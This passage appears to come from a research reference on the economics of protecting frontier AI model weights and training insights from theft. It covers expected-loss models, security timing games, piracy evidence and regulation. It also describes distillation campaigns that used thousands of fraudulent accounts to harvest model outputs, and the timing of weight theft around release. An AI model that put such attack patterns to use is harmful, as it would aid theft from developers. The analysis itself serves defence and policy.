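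Better data may matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public model recipes and public collections of training text, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The newest data reduced the computing needed to reach a given score 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, which suggests a thief could use a stolen data-filtering method with their own model design.

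Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, and they suspect that data quality matters less for very large models. They also argue that many design changes were valuable because they made large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments. Neither study measures reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years. The insights that developers most want to protect today may therefore have the least evidence about how long they stay valuable.

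### How long did older industries keep secrets?

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly technical information reached their rivals. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

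Rivals usually take longer to build on an idea than to learn of it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, by Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, used citations to trace the spread of ideas between American firms. The most common delay averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays should be longer than Mansfield's because a citation appears only after the second firm has done its own work and written it up. AI developers probably both learn of ideas and build on them faster, since DeepSeek needed only months to release a competitor to o1-preview.

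Stolen know-how can still be valuable to a country that is far behind. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used surviving records of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, to match 151,627 pieces of information from informants in the West to 16 industrial sectors by keyword. It then tested whether East German productivity caught up with West Germany's in the sectors that had received more information, using patent applications to account for each country's own research. It estimates that without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total return at roughly €10 billion a year.

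The gains came mainly from a few high-quality items and were largest in sectors where East German technology was already close to West Germany's. Both results fit the evidence from AI, where a handful of insights matter most and a thief needs the means to use them. The study doesn't show how long any single secret stayed valuable, because the informants kept delivering new ones for two decades.

In one slow case, described in Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper of the same title, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi in November 1986 for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered the main pieces between May and September 1988, 18 to 21 months later. East Germany, cut off by Western export controls, could still use them. An AI developer that waited that long for a rival's training method might by then have discovered the method itself or be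 able to read about it in a published paper.

Evidence from victims of espionage suggests that firms in fast-moving industries lose less from theft. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) compiles 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms from 1995 to 2024. After a successful theft, the firm's revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, and the effects lasted for up to a decade. Unsuccessful attempts had no such effects, which makes it more likely that the thefts caused the losses. But the revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a firm may depend on the same technology for many years. Frontier AI developers spend heavily on research and their technology changes quickly, so a decade of harm from one stolen training method seems unlikely, unless the method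 is as fundamental as the transformer.

### Likely shelf lives

Only some insights stay valuable longer than model weights. An idea that rivals can see in a product stays valuable for about as long as a model's lead over open-weight models, which is four to eight months. A hidden method may stay valuable two or three times as long, but that estimate relies heavily on Chinchilla scaling and on Mansfield's average for other industries. The ranges below assume that the holder publishes nothing and that nobody steals the insight.

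| Type of insight | Likely shelf life | Evidence and its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Idea visible in a product, such as reasoning models | 4 to 9 months | Weak: a single case, which dates the rival's product rather than its discovery |
| Rule for planning training runs, such as Chinchilla scaling | 1 to 2 years | Weak: one case, and other laboratories may have known the rule earlier |
| New model design, such as the transformer | 1 year to several years | Very weak: the transformer has stayed useful since 2017, but Google published it, so its secrecy was never put to the test |
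| Method of filtering or mixing training data | Perhaps 1 to 2 years | Very weak: Patel and Han measured the size of the gains at small scale, and the duration is a guess from Mansfield's average |
| Small change to training, such as a new way of keeping it stable | Weeks to about a year | Very weak: a guess based on small individual gains and on the modest computing behind many innovations in Barnett's catalogue |
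| Method for improving a trained model, such as human feedback | Months to several years | Almost none: researchers published the best-known example years before its main use |

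## How does an asset's useful life change what it is worth spending to protect it?

A long useful life usually makes an asset more worth protecting, because its owner loses more if it is stolen at any given time. But a long life also gives thieves more time. If thefts are frequent, somebody will probably steal a long-lived insight whatever the developer does, and slightly better security only delays the loss. Where the developer should spend its next dollar therefore depends on how often thieves succeed as well as on how long each asset lasts.

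### The expected loss

The simple model below is this reference's own illustration. It uses four quantities:

- V0 is the asset's competitive value when the developer finishes it.
- δ (delta) is the rate at which that value declines, so V0 × e^(−δt) is left after t years.
- h is the theft rate, the expected number of successful thefts a year.
- r is the discount rate, which makes a loss next year count for less than the same loss today. (Rediscovery by rivals, which had the letter r in the earlier formula for insights, is now part of δ.)

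Suppose the first theft costs the owner everything the asset is still worth. The chance that nobody has stolen it by time t is e^(−ht), and the chance of a theft in the next short interval dt is h dt. Multiplying these by the remaining value and the discount factor e^(−rt), then adding up over all future times, gives

expected loss = ∫ V0 × e^(−δt) × e^(−rt) × h × e^(−ht) dt = V0 × h / (h + r + δ)

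When an asset loses value quickly, δ is large and little is left by the time a thief succeeds.

This example assumes a half-life of four months for weights and 24 months for an insight, with a discount rate of 10% a year. Four months is slightly longer than the twelve weeks measured on OpenRouter, to allow for customers who switch more slowly, and 24 months is at the long end for a hidden training method. Dividing 0.693 by the half-life in years gives δ = 2.08 for the weights and 0.35 for the insight. After a year, the weights retain 12.5% of their value and the insight retains 71%.

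With one theft every five years on average (h = 0.2), the expected loss is 8.4% of V0 for the weights and 30.9% for the insight. If V0 is $1 billion for each, the expected losses are $84 million and $309 million.

Sales data give a rough estimate of V0 for weights. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at the same discount rate, a typical frontier version's lifetime revenue is worth 0.40 times its annualized revenue just after launch if the market doesn't grow, and 0.65 times if the market grows as fast as Anthropic's revenue has. A version that initially earns $10 billion a year is therefore worth $4 billion to $6.5 billion, before subtracting the cost of running it.

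### What a small improvement saves

The expected loss is what perfect protection would be worth, but real defences only lower h. The gain from a small cut, per unit of h, is

V0 × (r + δ) / (h + r + δ)²

At h = 0.2, this comes to 0.385 V0 for the weights and 1.068 V0 for the insight. Lowering the theft rate from 0.20 to 0.19 therefore saves about $4 million on weights worth $1 billion and about $11 million on an insight worth the same, so money is better spent protecting the insight. The table shows how this changes as thefts become more frequent.

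| Thefts per year (h) | Expected loss, weights | Expected loss, insight | Gain per unit cut in h, weights | Gain per unit cut in h, insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.4% | 30.9% | 0.385 V0 | 1.068 V0 |
| 0.5 | 18.7% | 52.8% | 0.304 V0 | 0.498 V0 |
| 1 | 31.5% | 69.1% | 0.216 V0 | 0.213 V0 |
| 2 | 47.9% | 81.7% | 0.125 V0 | 0.075 V0 |

At two thefts a year, the insight still has a much larger expected loss than the weights, but a small improvement in security is worth more when it protects the weights. The insight will stay valuable for years, so if a defence stops one thief, another will probably succeed while most of that value remains. The weights lose most of their value within months, so a short delay can hold off theft until most of that value is gone.

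The two gains are equal when

h = √((r + δ for weights) × (r + δ for insights)) = √(2.18 × 0.447) ≈ 0.99

or about one theft a year. Below that rate, a small cut is worth more on the insight, and above it, on the weights.

A similar result appears in the Gordon–Loeb model, a standard model of security spending that covers a single period, so the asset doesn't lose value over time. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) analyzes one version in which it is best to spend nothing when an asset is either already fairly safe or very vulnerable.

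The reversal applies only to small improvements. If a developer could cut thefts from two a year to one every five years, it would save 39% of V0 on the weights and 51% on the insight. Starting from two thefts a year, protecting the insight saves more whenever the new defences bring the rate below about 0.49 a year.

### How far does the result depend on the lifetimes?

Other plausible lifetimes move the crossover only moderately. Zhang and colleagues' central estimates of δ are 3.2 for model versions and 0.5 to 0.7 for the capability a developer carries into later models. These rates put the crossover between 1.4 and 1.6 thefts a year. At h = 0.2, the longer-lived asset still gains about three times as much from a small cut as the shorter-lived one.

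Some insights lose their value sooner, such as an idea that rivals can see in a product, which has a half-life of perhaps six months. For such an idea, a small cut at h = 0.2 is worth 0.52 V0, only about a third more than for weights. Given how uncertain all these lifetimes are, that difference is too small to base a budget on.

The crossover also depends on giving both assets the same total value. To be worth $1 billion, weights that lose value this fast have to earn $2.2 billion a year at first, while the insight has to earn or save only about $450 million. If both started with the same yearly income, the gain from a small cut in the theft rate would be that income divided by (h + r + δ)². That gain would be larger for the insight at every theft rate, and nearly three times as large at two thefts a year. Protecting the weights is therefore worth more at high theft rates only because they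 earn far more at the start.

### Unequal values, theft rates and costs

Nobody has measured h. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. That is weak evidence of a low rate. If three developers had each gone three years without a theft, the true rate could still be as high as one theft per developer every three years, at 95% confidence. A spy agency would also keep a successful theft secret.

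Insights probably leak more often than weights because more people hold them, and this can matter more than the difference in lifetimes. If thieves take weights 0.2 times a year on average, a small cut in the theft rate is worth more for an equally valuable insight than for the weights only if thieves take the insight less than about 0.63 times a year.

The cost of lowering h also differs between assets. The table shows how much a developer would save by spending $10 million to protect either the weights or the insight. The insight is worth $1 billion in every row, and the weights are too, except in the second.

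| Situation | Saved on weights | Saved on insight |
|---|---|---|
| Both have h = 0.2, and $10 million cuts either rate by 0.02 | $8 million | $22 million |
| The same, but the weights are worth $4 billion | $31 million | $22 million |
| Both have h = 0.2, but $10 million cuts the insight's rate by only 0.005 | $8 million | $5 million |
| The insight has h = 2, and $10 million cuts either rate by 0.02 | $8 million | $2 million |
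| The insight has h = 2, and $10 million cuts either rate by a tenth | $8 million | $16 million |

The last two rows differ only in how much the spending reduces theft. If thieves take an insight twice a year, a fixed cut of 0.02 thefts a year hardly matters, while a 10% cut prevents 0.2 thefts a year. Some defences plausibly work more like the percentage cut. For example, limiting the number of employees who know a method might prevent the same share of leaks however many there are.

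The rule is to spend each dollar where it saves the most value:

value saved per dollar = V0 × (r + δ) / (h + r + δ)² × cut in h per dollar

The developer should stop adding protection when the next dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. Spending $10 million to protect the weights in the first row would therefore be a mistake even if the insight did not exist.

So far, the developer has paid once for a reduction in the risk of theft that lasts as long as the asset does. But many defences, such as guards and monitoring staff, have to be paid for every month, so protecting a long-lived insight costs more in total. In the first month, with h = 0.2 and equal V0, preventing a theft saves 92% of V0 for the weights and 69% for the insight. The saving is smaller for the insight because a later thief is more likely to take it anyway. A month of equally effective protection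 is therefore worth a third more for new weights than for a new insight. After about two months, the weights have lost so much value that a month of protection is worth more for the insight.

### Thieves who choose their moment

Thieves consider what an asset is worth before they attack, so a constant rate describes random accidents better than it describes theft. The published models that come closest to capturing this build on FlipIt, a game that researchers at the security company RSA devised to study stealthy attacks. A defender and an attacker compete for a resource, such as a password, that yields value to whoever controls it. Either player can pay to seize control at any time, but neither knows who has control until making a move.

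Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues (2019), in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, added a resource that loses value at a constant rate. If both sides move at random times, the attacker's share of the total value is

h / (h + d + ρ)

where h is how often the attacker moves, d is how often the defender does, and ρ is the rate of decline. With d = 0 and ρ = r + δ, this is the same fraction as in the expected-loss formula. Setting d to zero suits stolen weights, because a developer can't take back a copy. A positive d suits an intruder with a stolen password, whom the developer can shut out by changing it.

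In this game, the defender does less to protect an asset that loses value faster. Compared with the defender of a longer-lived asset, this defender starts to act at a higher attack rate, gives up at a lower one, and acts less often in between. The shorter-lived asset never gets more protection because the comparison holds starting income constant instead of total value.

In the game, a defensive move is also worthwhile only below a certain cost. With the example's lifetimes, a move to protect the weights is never worthwhile if it costs more than about six weeks of their starting income, however often thieves attack. For the insight, the limit is nearly seven months of starting income. These limits assume that the cost of a move falls as fast as the asset's value, which is unrealistic for salaries or hardware.

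An attack isn't worthwhile if it costs more than the stolen asset will still earn the thief. If the thief's benefit fades as fast as the owner's, the most an attacker should spend is 5.5 months of starting income for the weights and 27 months for the insight. A short useful life can therefore lower the theft rate as well as the loss from each theft, so assuming the same theft rate h for both assets may overstate the danger to the weights.

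An asset may lose value much more slowly for a thief than for its owner. In one example from Merlevede and colleagues, the resource loses 58% of its value to the defender in each unit of time, but only 0.5% of its value to the attacker. In the outcome that suits both sides best, the defender does nothing and still gets 92% of the value it could have had, because the attacker usually arrives late. The attacker gets 88% of its possible value, after subtracting the cost of attacking. A developer that considers only its own losses could therefore rationally choose not to defend an asset that is still very useful to a thief.

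### Defences that change as the asset ages

Constant effort makes little sense for an asset that is losing value. The follow-up game in *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing* (Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) lets both sides act less often as the value falls. Each side moves whenever the asset has earned a further fixed amount of value, rather than after a fixed time. With the example's lifetimes, a developer that audited its security each time an asset had earned another quarter of its total value would audit the weights after 1.6, 3.8 and 7.6 months, and the insight after 7.7, 18.6 and 37 months.

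This game has a finite number of moves, because further attacks and defence eventually become pointless. If the cost of a move stays constant instead of falling with the asset's value, the total cost at most doubles. The game can therefore also describe assets like a digital key that expires soon, whose value falls much faster than the cost of guarding it.

An owner can also affect how quickly stolen information goes out of date. Crosara, Laurenti and Badia (2023), in *It Is Rude to Ask a Sensor Its Age-of-Information*, study a sender whose updates are sometimes captured by an eavesdropper. The sender chooses how often to transmit by weighing how current the receiver's information is against how current the eavesdropper's is. A developer faces a similar trade-off in deciding how often to release models, since each release makes earlier stolen weights less valuable but gives thieves something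 newer to steal.

### Attacks that take time

Stealing quickly may cost more than stealing slowly. *An Economic Model for Quantum Key-Recovery Attacks against Ideal Ciphers* (Harsha and Blocki, 2020) considers an attacker who wants to break an encryption key with a future quantum computer. Finishing in a tenth of the time requires a hundred times as many machines and costs ten times as much. The attacker goes ahead only if the cost is less than the information's value when the attack ends. If the information becomes worthless on a known date, the cheapest successful plan is to finish just before then.

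This suggests that a long operation is a poor way to steal a particular model's weights for commercial use. The operations that RAND's SL4 is meant to stop last about a year. If one began on the day a model was finished, the weights would have lost seven eighths of their value by the time it succeeded. An attacker who breaks in early and stays can avoid this loss by waiting for the next model and taking its weights when they are new.

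Attackers can also choose between assets. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) analyses a game in which both sides divide limited resources among several components and the attacker can observe the defence. If thieves can see that a developer guards its weights well, some may go after its insights instead. Spending to protect the weights would then raise the theft rate of the insights, which the value-per-dollar rule leaves out.

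### Repeated and undetected thefts

An asset may retain some competitive value after the first theft, since a single thief may keep it secret or lack the chips to use it fully. *Keeping Secrets*, by Henry and Ruiz Aliseda, models a secret whose value falls as more parties hold it, and finds that the original holder can still earn a great deal even when its protection looks weak.

The expected-loss formula can allow for this. If each theft takes a share k of the remaining value, the expected loss is

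V0 × kh / (kh + r + δ)

With k = 0.25, each theft does a quarter of the damage of one that takes everything. This moves the crossover between weights and insights from about one theft a year to about four, which makes it more likely that the next dollar is better spent protecting insights.

Attacks may also come in clusters, for example after hackers discover a flaw in widely used software. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) simulate an organisation that can raise its spending when attacks increase. This flexible plan produces up to 15% more net benefit than the best constant rate of spending. But it beat a plan that ignored clustering and assumed the right average number of attacks by at most 0.6%. When that plan assumed less than half the true average, the flexible plan's advantage was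 8% to 11%. Estimating how often attacks happen therefore seems to matter more than predicting when they will cluster. However, the simulated organisation faced dozens of attacks a year, and the results could be different for a few rare, large thefts.

Undetected thefts make that estimate hard to get. Merlevede and colleagues cite data showing that organisations take about 200 days on average to detect a successful attack. By then, the weights in the example would have lost 68% of their value and the insight 17%. Discovering the intruder could still protect the next model, but it would be too late to save much of the stolen model's commercial value.

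### Value that ends suddenly or never quite runs out

An asset can keep its full value until a rival publishes the same method, then lose it all at once. If publication is equally likely at any time, the formula for gradual decay still gives the expected loss from theft, but δ now means the yearly rate at which such publications occur.

A known end date needs a different formula. If an asset keeps its full value until time T and then becomes worthless, the expected loss is

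V0 × h / (h + r) × (1 − e^(−(h + r)T))

A developer that plans to publish a method in six months has an expected loss of 9.3% of V0 at h = 0.2. It has no competitive reason to guard the method once it is published.

Some assets lose value quickly at first and then more and more slowly. One might lose half its value in the first year, then take two years to halve again and four years to halve a third time. If that pattern continued, the total value it yields would grow without limit. *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing* (2023) proves that for resources of this kind, the attacker and defender in the game FlipIt should behave as if the value never declined. How quickly an insight loses the first half of its value is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it deserves if part of its value lasts for decades.

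## When in a model's life does protection matter most?

The calculations so far start when a developer finishes a model, but customers may wait months before they can use it. During that time, a rival generally has to steal the model to copy it. After release, the rival can distill it instead. The developer also makes more copies of the weights to serve its customers, which gives thieves more targets. A theft therefore does the most damage before release, but may be more likely afterwards.

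### From training to replacement

Developers publish little about who can access their models' weights or how many copies exist, so the middle columns of this table are based on how companies generally train and run models.

| Stage | What a thief would gain | Who can reach the weights | Copies | How a rival could copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An unfinished model | The training team and the people who run the machines | One in use, plus saved snapshots | Theft |
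| Internal deployment | A finished model that no outsider has | The same people, plus those who test and adjust the model | Enough to serve the staff | Theft, or distillation through a leaked staff account |
| Release | A current model without its owner's safeguards or usage limits | Also the people who run the customer service, sometimes at other companies | Many, often in several data centres | Theft, or distillation through customer accounts |
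| Replacement | A model that rivals have matched or soon will | Much the same people | Fewer, until the developer retires the model | Theft or distillation, though both now gain less |

During training, engineers regularly save a snapshot of the weights so that they can resume after a fault. A snapshot from halfway through a $1 billion run contains the results of about $500 million of computing. But a thief needs chips, data and code to finish the run, and a thief who has all three may prefer to steal the training recipe, which also helps with later models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design their models.

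After training, the developer tests the model and uses it inside the company. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months at this stage. Google also trained a coding assistant on its private data, which its engineers use and which it keeps internal.

Most employees can use an internal model without handling its weights, but their access can leak too. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI. Anyone who found the leak in time could have queried those models and trained another model on the answers, without stealing any weights.

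Developers also modify a model often while they test it. Each change requires somebody to read and rewrite the weights, whereas a released model can run for months without changes. So internal deployment is not clearly safer than release, even though fewer copies exist.

### How much of the lead is left on release day?

Cloutier and colleagues assumed that Anthropic had Mythos for 114 days before the public could use it as Fable. Suppose an equally good open-weight model appears four months (122 days) after the public release. The table shows how long a head start a thief would get by stealing the weights on different dates.

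| Date of theft | Days until the public can use the model | Days until a free equivalent appears |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | 114 | 236 |
| Halfway to release | 57 | 179 |
| Release day | 0 | 122 |
| Two months after release | 0 | 61 |

A thief who waits until release day loses 48% of the possible head start. That loss would be 64% if the developer held the model back for 218 days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and 20% if the delay were only a month.

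The developer's sales, by contrast, begin at release, so a theft at any earlier time threatens all of them. If sales then decline with a four-month half-life, 84% of their value is still to come one month after release, and 50% after four months.

The danger also depends on how often thieves succeed at each stage. If the damage from a theft is proportional to the thief's head start, the expected damage per day on release day equals that at the end of training if release makes successful thefts 1.9 times as frequent. Copying the weights to several new data centres could plausibly cause such an increase.

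Concentrating protection around a model's release therefore makes sense only if it starts when training ends, which in this example is nearly four months before release. Relaxing protection soon after release would also be a mistake if the additional copies have made theft much more likely.

### Evidence from games and films

Computer game publishers have tried this kind of temporary protection for years. Many use Denuvo, software meant to stop people from playing a PC game they haven't bought. The protection lasts until hackers disable, or "crack", it. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

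Most publishers don't disclose their sales, so Volckmann used the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players to estimate how quickly sales declined. He then compared revenue before and after cracks appeared. A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that the loss was 5% for cracks after six weeks. After twelve weeks, it was close to zero.

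Volckmann found no sign that price, popularity or genre affected how soon a crack appeared, according to TechSpot. The timing therefore seems to have been close to random, which matters because the comparison would be misleading if hackers cracked the most popular games first. The study's main weakness is that it estimates sales from reviews and player numbers, which may not fall at the same rate as revenue. It also covers only games protected by Denuvo, so it provides no direct evidence about games sold without it.

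The losses mostly reflect how quickly games stop selling. The loss falls from 20% to 5% when a crack comes about six weeks later, so a game's remaining revenue halves roughly every three weeks. At that rate, a crack after twelve weeks would cost a little over 1%, which fits Volckmann's result.

Frontier models lose value more slowly than games. With the twelve-week half-life that Zhang and colleagues measured on OpenRouter, a model takes 24 weeks to lose the share of its value that a game loses in six, and 48 weeks to lose the share that a game loses in twelve. A three-month protection window for a game therefore corresponds to about eleven months for a model, or sixteen months if the model's half-life is four months.

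Game publishers may also win customers by removing Denuvo, which many players dislike because it can slow games down. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes Volckmann's conclusion that "there is little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", and several large publishers do remove it some months after launch. AI developers lack this incentive, because their customers gain little when a developer guards old weights less carefully.

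Films provide evidence about theft before release. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Pre-Release Movie Piracy* (Ma, Montgomery and colleagues, 2014) used data from a file-sharing site to compare films that leaked before they reached cinemas with films that leaked afterwards. Early leaks reduced box-office revenue by 19.1% relative to later ones. Studios had long focused on protecting films before release because they assumed that early piracy was especially harmful, but little rigorous research had tested this.

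The 19.1% figure measures only the extra harm from an early leak, because the films in the comparison were also pirated. *The Dual Impact of Movie Piracy* estimated the total harm for major US releases from 2006 to 2008. Without piracy while they were in cinemas, the films would have earned about 15% more, or $1.3 billion a year. Piracy hurt early sales the most.

Both film studies rely on data from a file-sharing site, which may miss other kinds of piracy. Early leaks also aren't random. If they were more common among certain kinds of films, part of the 19.1% could reflect differences between the films rather than the effect of the leaks.

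The percentages don't apply to AI. Piracy hurts a film or game because people who might have paid for it get a free copy. A government that steals a frontier model would probably keep it secret, and the developer might lose no customers. A rival company could use the stolen model to improve its own products, so the developer would lose sales only later.

An AI model is useful to its developer even before its release, and would be just as useful to a thief, whereas a film earns nothing until it is released. Twelve weeks of protection are enough for a game because the publisher's revenue and the pirates' interest both fade after launch, but a state may still want an AI model that no longer earns its developer much.

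### Does a follower have to steal unreleased models?

AI Frontiers argues that a country or company can't reach the frontier by stealing released models. By the time a model is public, its developer may be working with a better one, so the thief would remain a fast follower. To catch up, it would have to steal internal models as soon as they finish training. Training costs, which were approaching $1 billion in 2025, and US controls on chip exports make such theft more attractive than building an equal model from scratch.

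When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had performed at gold-medal level on problems from a leading mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months. Someone who stole GPT-5 would not have gained that ability. Companies also have more reason to keep a model internal if it speeds up their research, since releasing it would help competitors speed up theirs.

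The argument is convincing if the thief wants to match the leader, but less so if the thief would be satisfied with a smaller gain. In the example above, stealing the weights on release day still puts the thief four months ahead of anyone who relies on open-weight models.

Stealing an unreleased model doesn't keep a thief at the frontier for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, so they would release about two others during the 114 days in which the stolen model was still secret. To keep up, the thief would have to improve the stolen model or stay in the developer's systems and steal again. Finding and removing intruders therefore matters as much as stopping any one theft.

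### Distillation starts on release day

Once a model is released, rivals can train their own models on its outputs, which is cheaper than stealing its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer.

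MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. All three focused on what Claude did better than other models, including programming, using software tools and reasoning over long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it identified the companies from technical traces such as IP addresses and, in DeepSeek's case, linked accounts to particular researchers.

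The number of queries varies widely between cases. According to Lawfare, Google reported one campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, less than a hundredth of MiniMax's total. How much a rival learns probably depends more on which questions it asks than on how many, so the totals are a poor measure of how much ability each company gained.

MiniMax's distillation campaign is the best evidence on timing, because Anthropic discovered it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Defences against distillation therefore have to work from the day a model goes on sale.

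In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. The agencies described campaigns going back to late 2024 and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they also mentioned MiniMax's switch within 24 hours. This is probably the case Anthropic had already described, so it doesn't show that other companies react as quickly.

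Distillers also use older models. The agencies said that Moonshot used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, to train its Kimi K2 model more than a year later. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models in total. An older model may be good enough for some tasks and is often cheaper to query.

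### How quickly does distillation help a rival?

Researchers disagree about how much a few weeks of access to a model can help a rival develop its own. In July 2026, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios of the White House said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, objected that Fable had been public only since 1 July. He says in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) that two weeks would not have been enough to distil that much data, train a model and release it. Cloutier and colleagues' dates imply that Fable became public in early June, but that still leaves only about five weeks before K3 was unveiled.

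Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI objected more broadly that distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He argued that if training on a better model's answers were enough, everyone could easily catch up with K3 by training on its answers. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusation unfounded.

These objections make it unlikely that K3 got most of its ability from Fable, but they are weaker evidence against Moonshot having used Fable at all. A company that has already distilled older models can add a new model's answers late in training, and MiniMax's quick switch suggests that companies change sources during a project.

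A second case suggests that distillation could help a competitor within about two months of a model's release. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, according to the agencies, Z.ai had collected billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, which tested GLM-5.2's cyber skills, suggested in June that Z.ai might have distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was then less than two months old. But outsiders can't inspect GLM-5.2's training data to confirm this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

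Stealing a released model's weights benefits rivals less if they can distil the model. A thief who runs the model can still question it without paying the developer or being blocked, and can see output that the developer hides from customers. The thief can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, which customers usually don't get in full. A second model learns more from these probabilities than from the chosen word alone.

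Developers can reduce the benefit of distillation without withdrawing a model. Anthropic looks for large numbers of accounts that ask similar questions, and shares what it finds with other companies. The US agencies also recommended giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, so that they don't switch to another account. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would have no way to know. None of these measures protects weights, so if a developer responds to distillation at release by moving money away from guarding weights, it leaves them more exposed just when it has made more copies of them.

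### Do current rules treat unreleased models differently?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, applies mainly to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no minimum level of security and lets developers remove details from the published version that would weaken their defences.

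SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased" weights. The term could cover only models that nobody outside the company can use yet, or it could also cover any model whose developer hasn't published the weights, such as Claude. The law elsewhere requires developers to state a model's "release date", which supports the narrower reading. But it uses a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others, so legislators could have written "undeployed" if they had meant the narrower reading. The broader reading makes more sense as security policy, since a developer that sells access to a model still has to keep its weights secret. SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that legislators wanted stronger protection before release.

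Other parts of the law cover internal deployment more clearly. Large developers must assess the risk of catastrophe from their own use of a model and send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They must also report certain incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Developers would not have to report a theft that cost them billions of dollars but hurt nobody, so the reports will provide little evidence of how often thieves succeed.

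OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, has an entry on protecting unreleased weights. OpenAI encrypts these weights, continuously monitors access to them and may require more than one person to approve access. The framework also commits OpenAI to protecting model weights in general, so it doesn't imply that the company guards released models less carefully.

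OpenAI's safety rules depend on both what a model can do and how close it is to release. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before releasing it. If a model reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

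Those reviews are natural times for the developer to check its defences. But a review before staff use comes after training, when a finished copy of the weights already exists. A developer that waited until then to improve security would leave the model exposed when it is most valuable.

Protection during development can be expensive. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI's new safety monitoring would add 20% to its computing overhead during development. Most of that monitoring is for detecting dangerous behaviour by the models, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of detecting theft.

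Z.ai kept its weights secret for an unusually short time before releasing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is very good at finding security flaws. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone who stole the weights would have gained at most a two-week head start. When a model has a fixed publication date, extra security for a few weeks beforehand is easy to justify, but guarding the weights after publication would be pointless.

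Rules for securing model weights are common even where they don't depend on the stage of a model's life. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found measures to secure weights in 11 of them. It also notes that the policies differ substantially in their approach.

### How does delay protect a perishable asset?

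Weights are large and lose their value quickly, so a developer can protect them by making sure that they can leave only slowly. It can limit how much data the computers that hold the weights may send out each second. If the file has size S and the limit is b, copying the file takes S / b. With a half-life of H, the share of the value left when the copy is complete is

2^(−S / (b × H))

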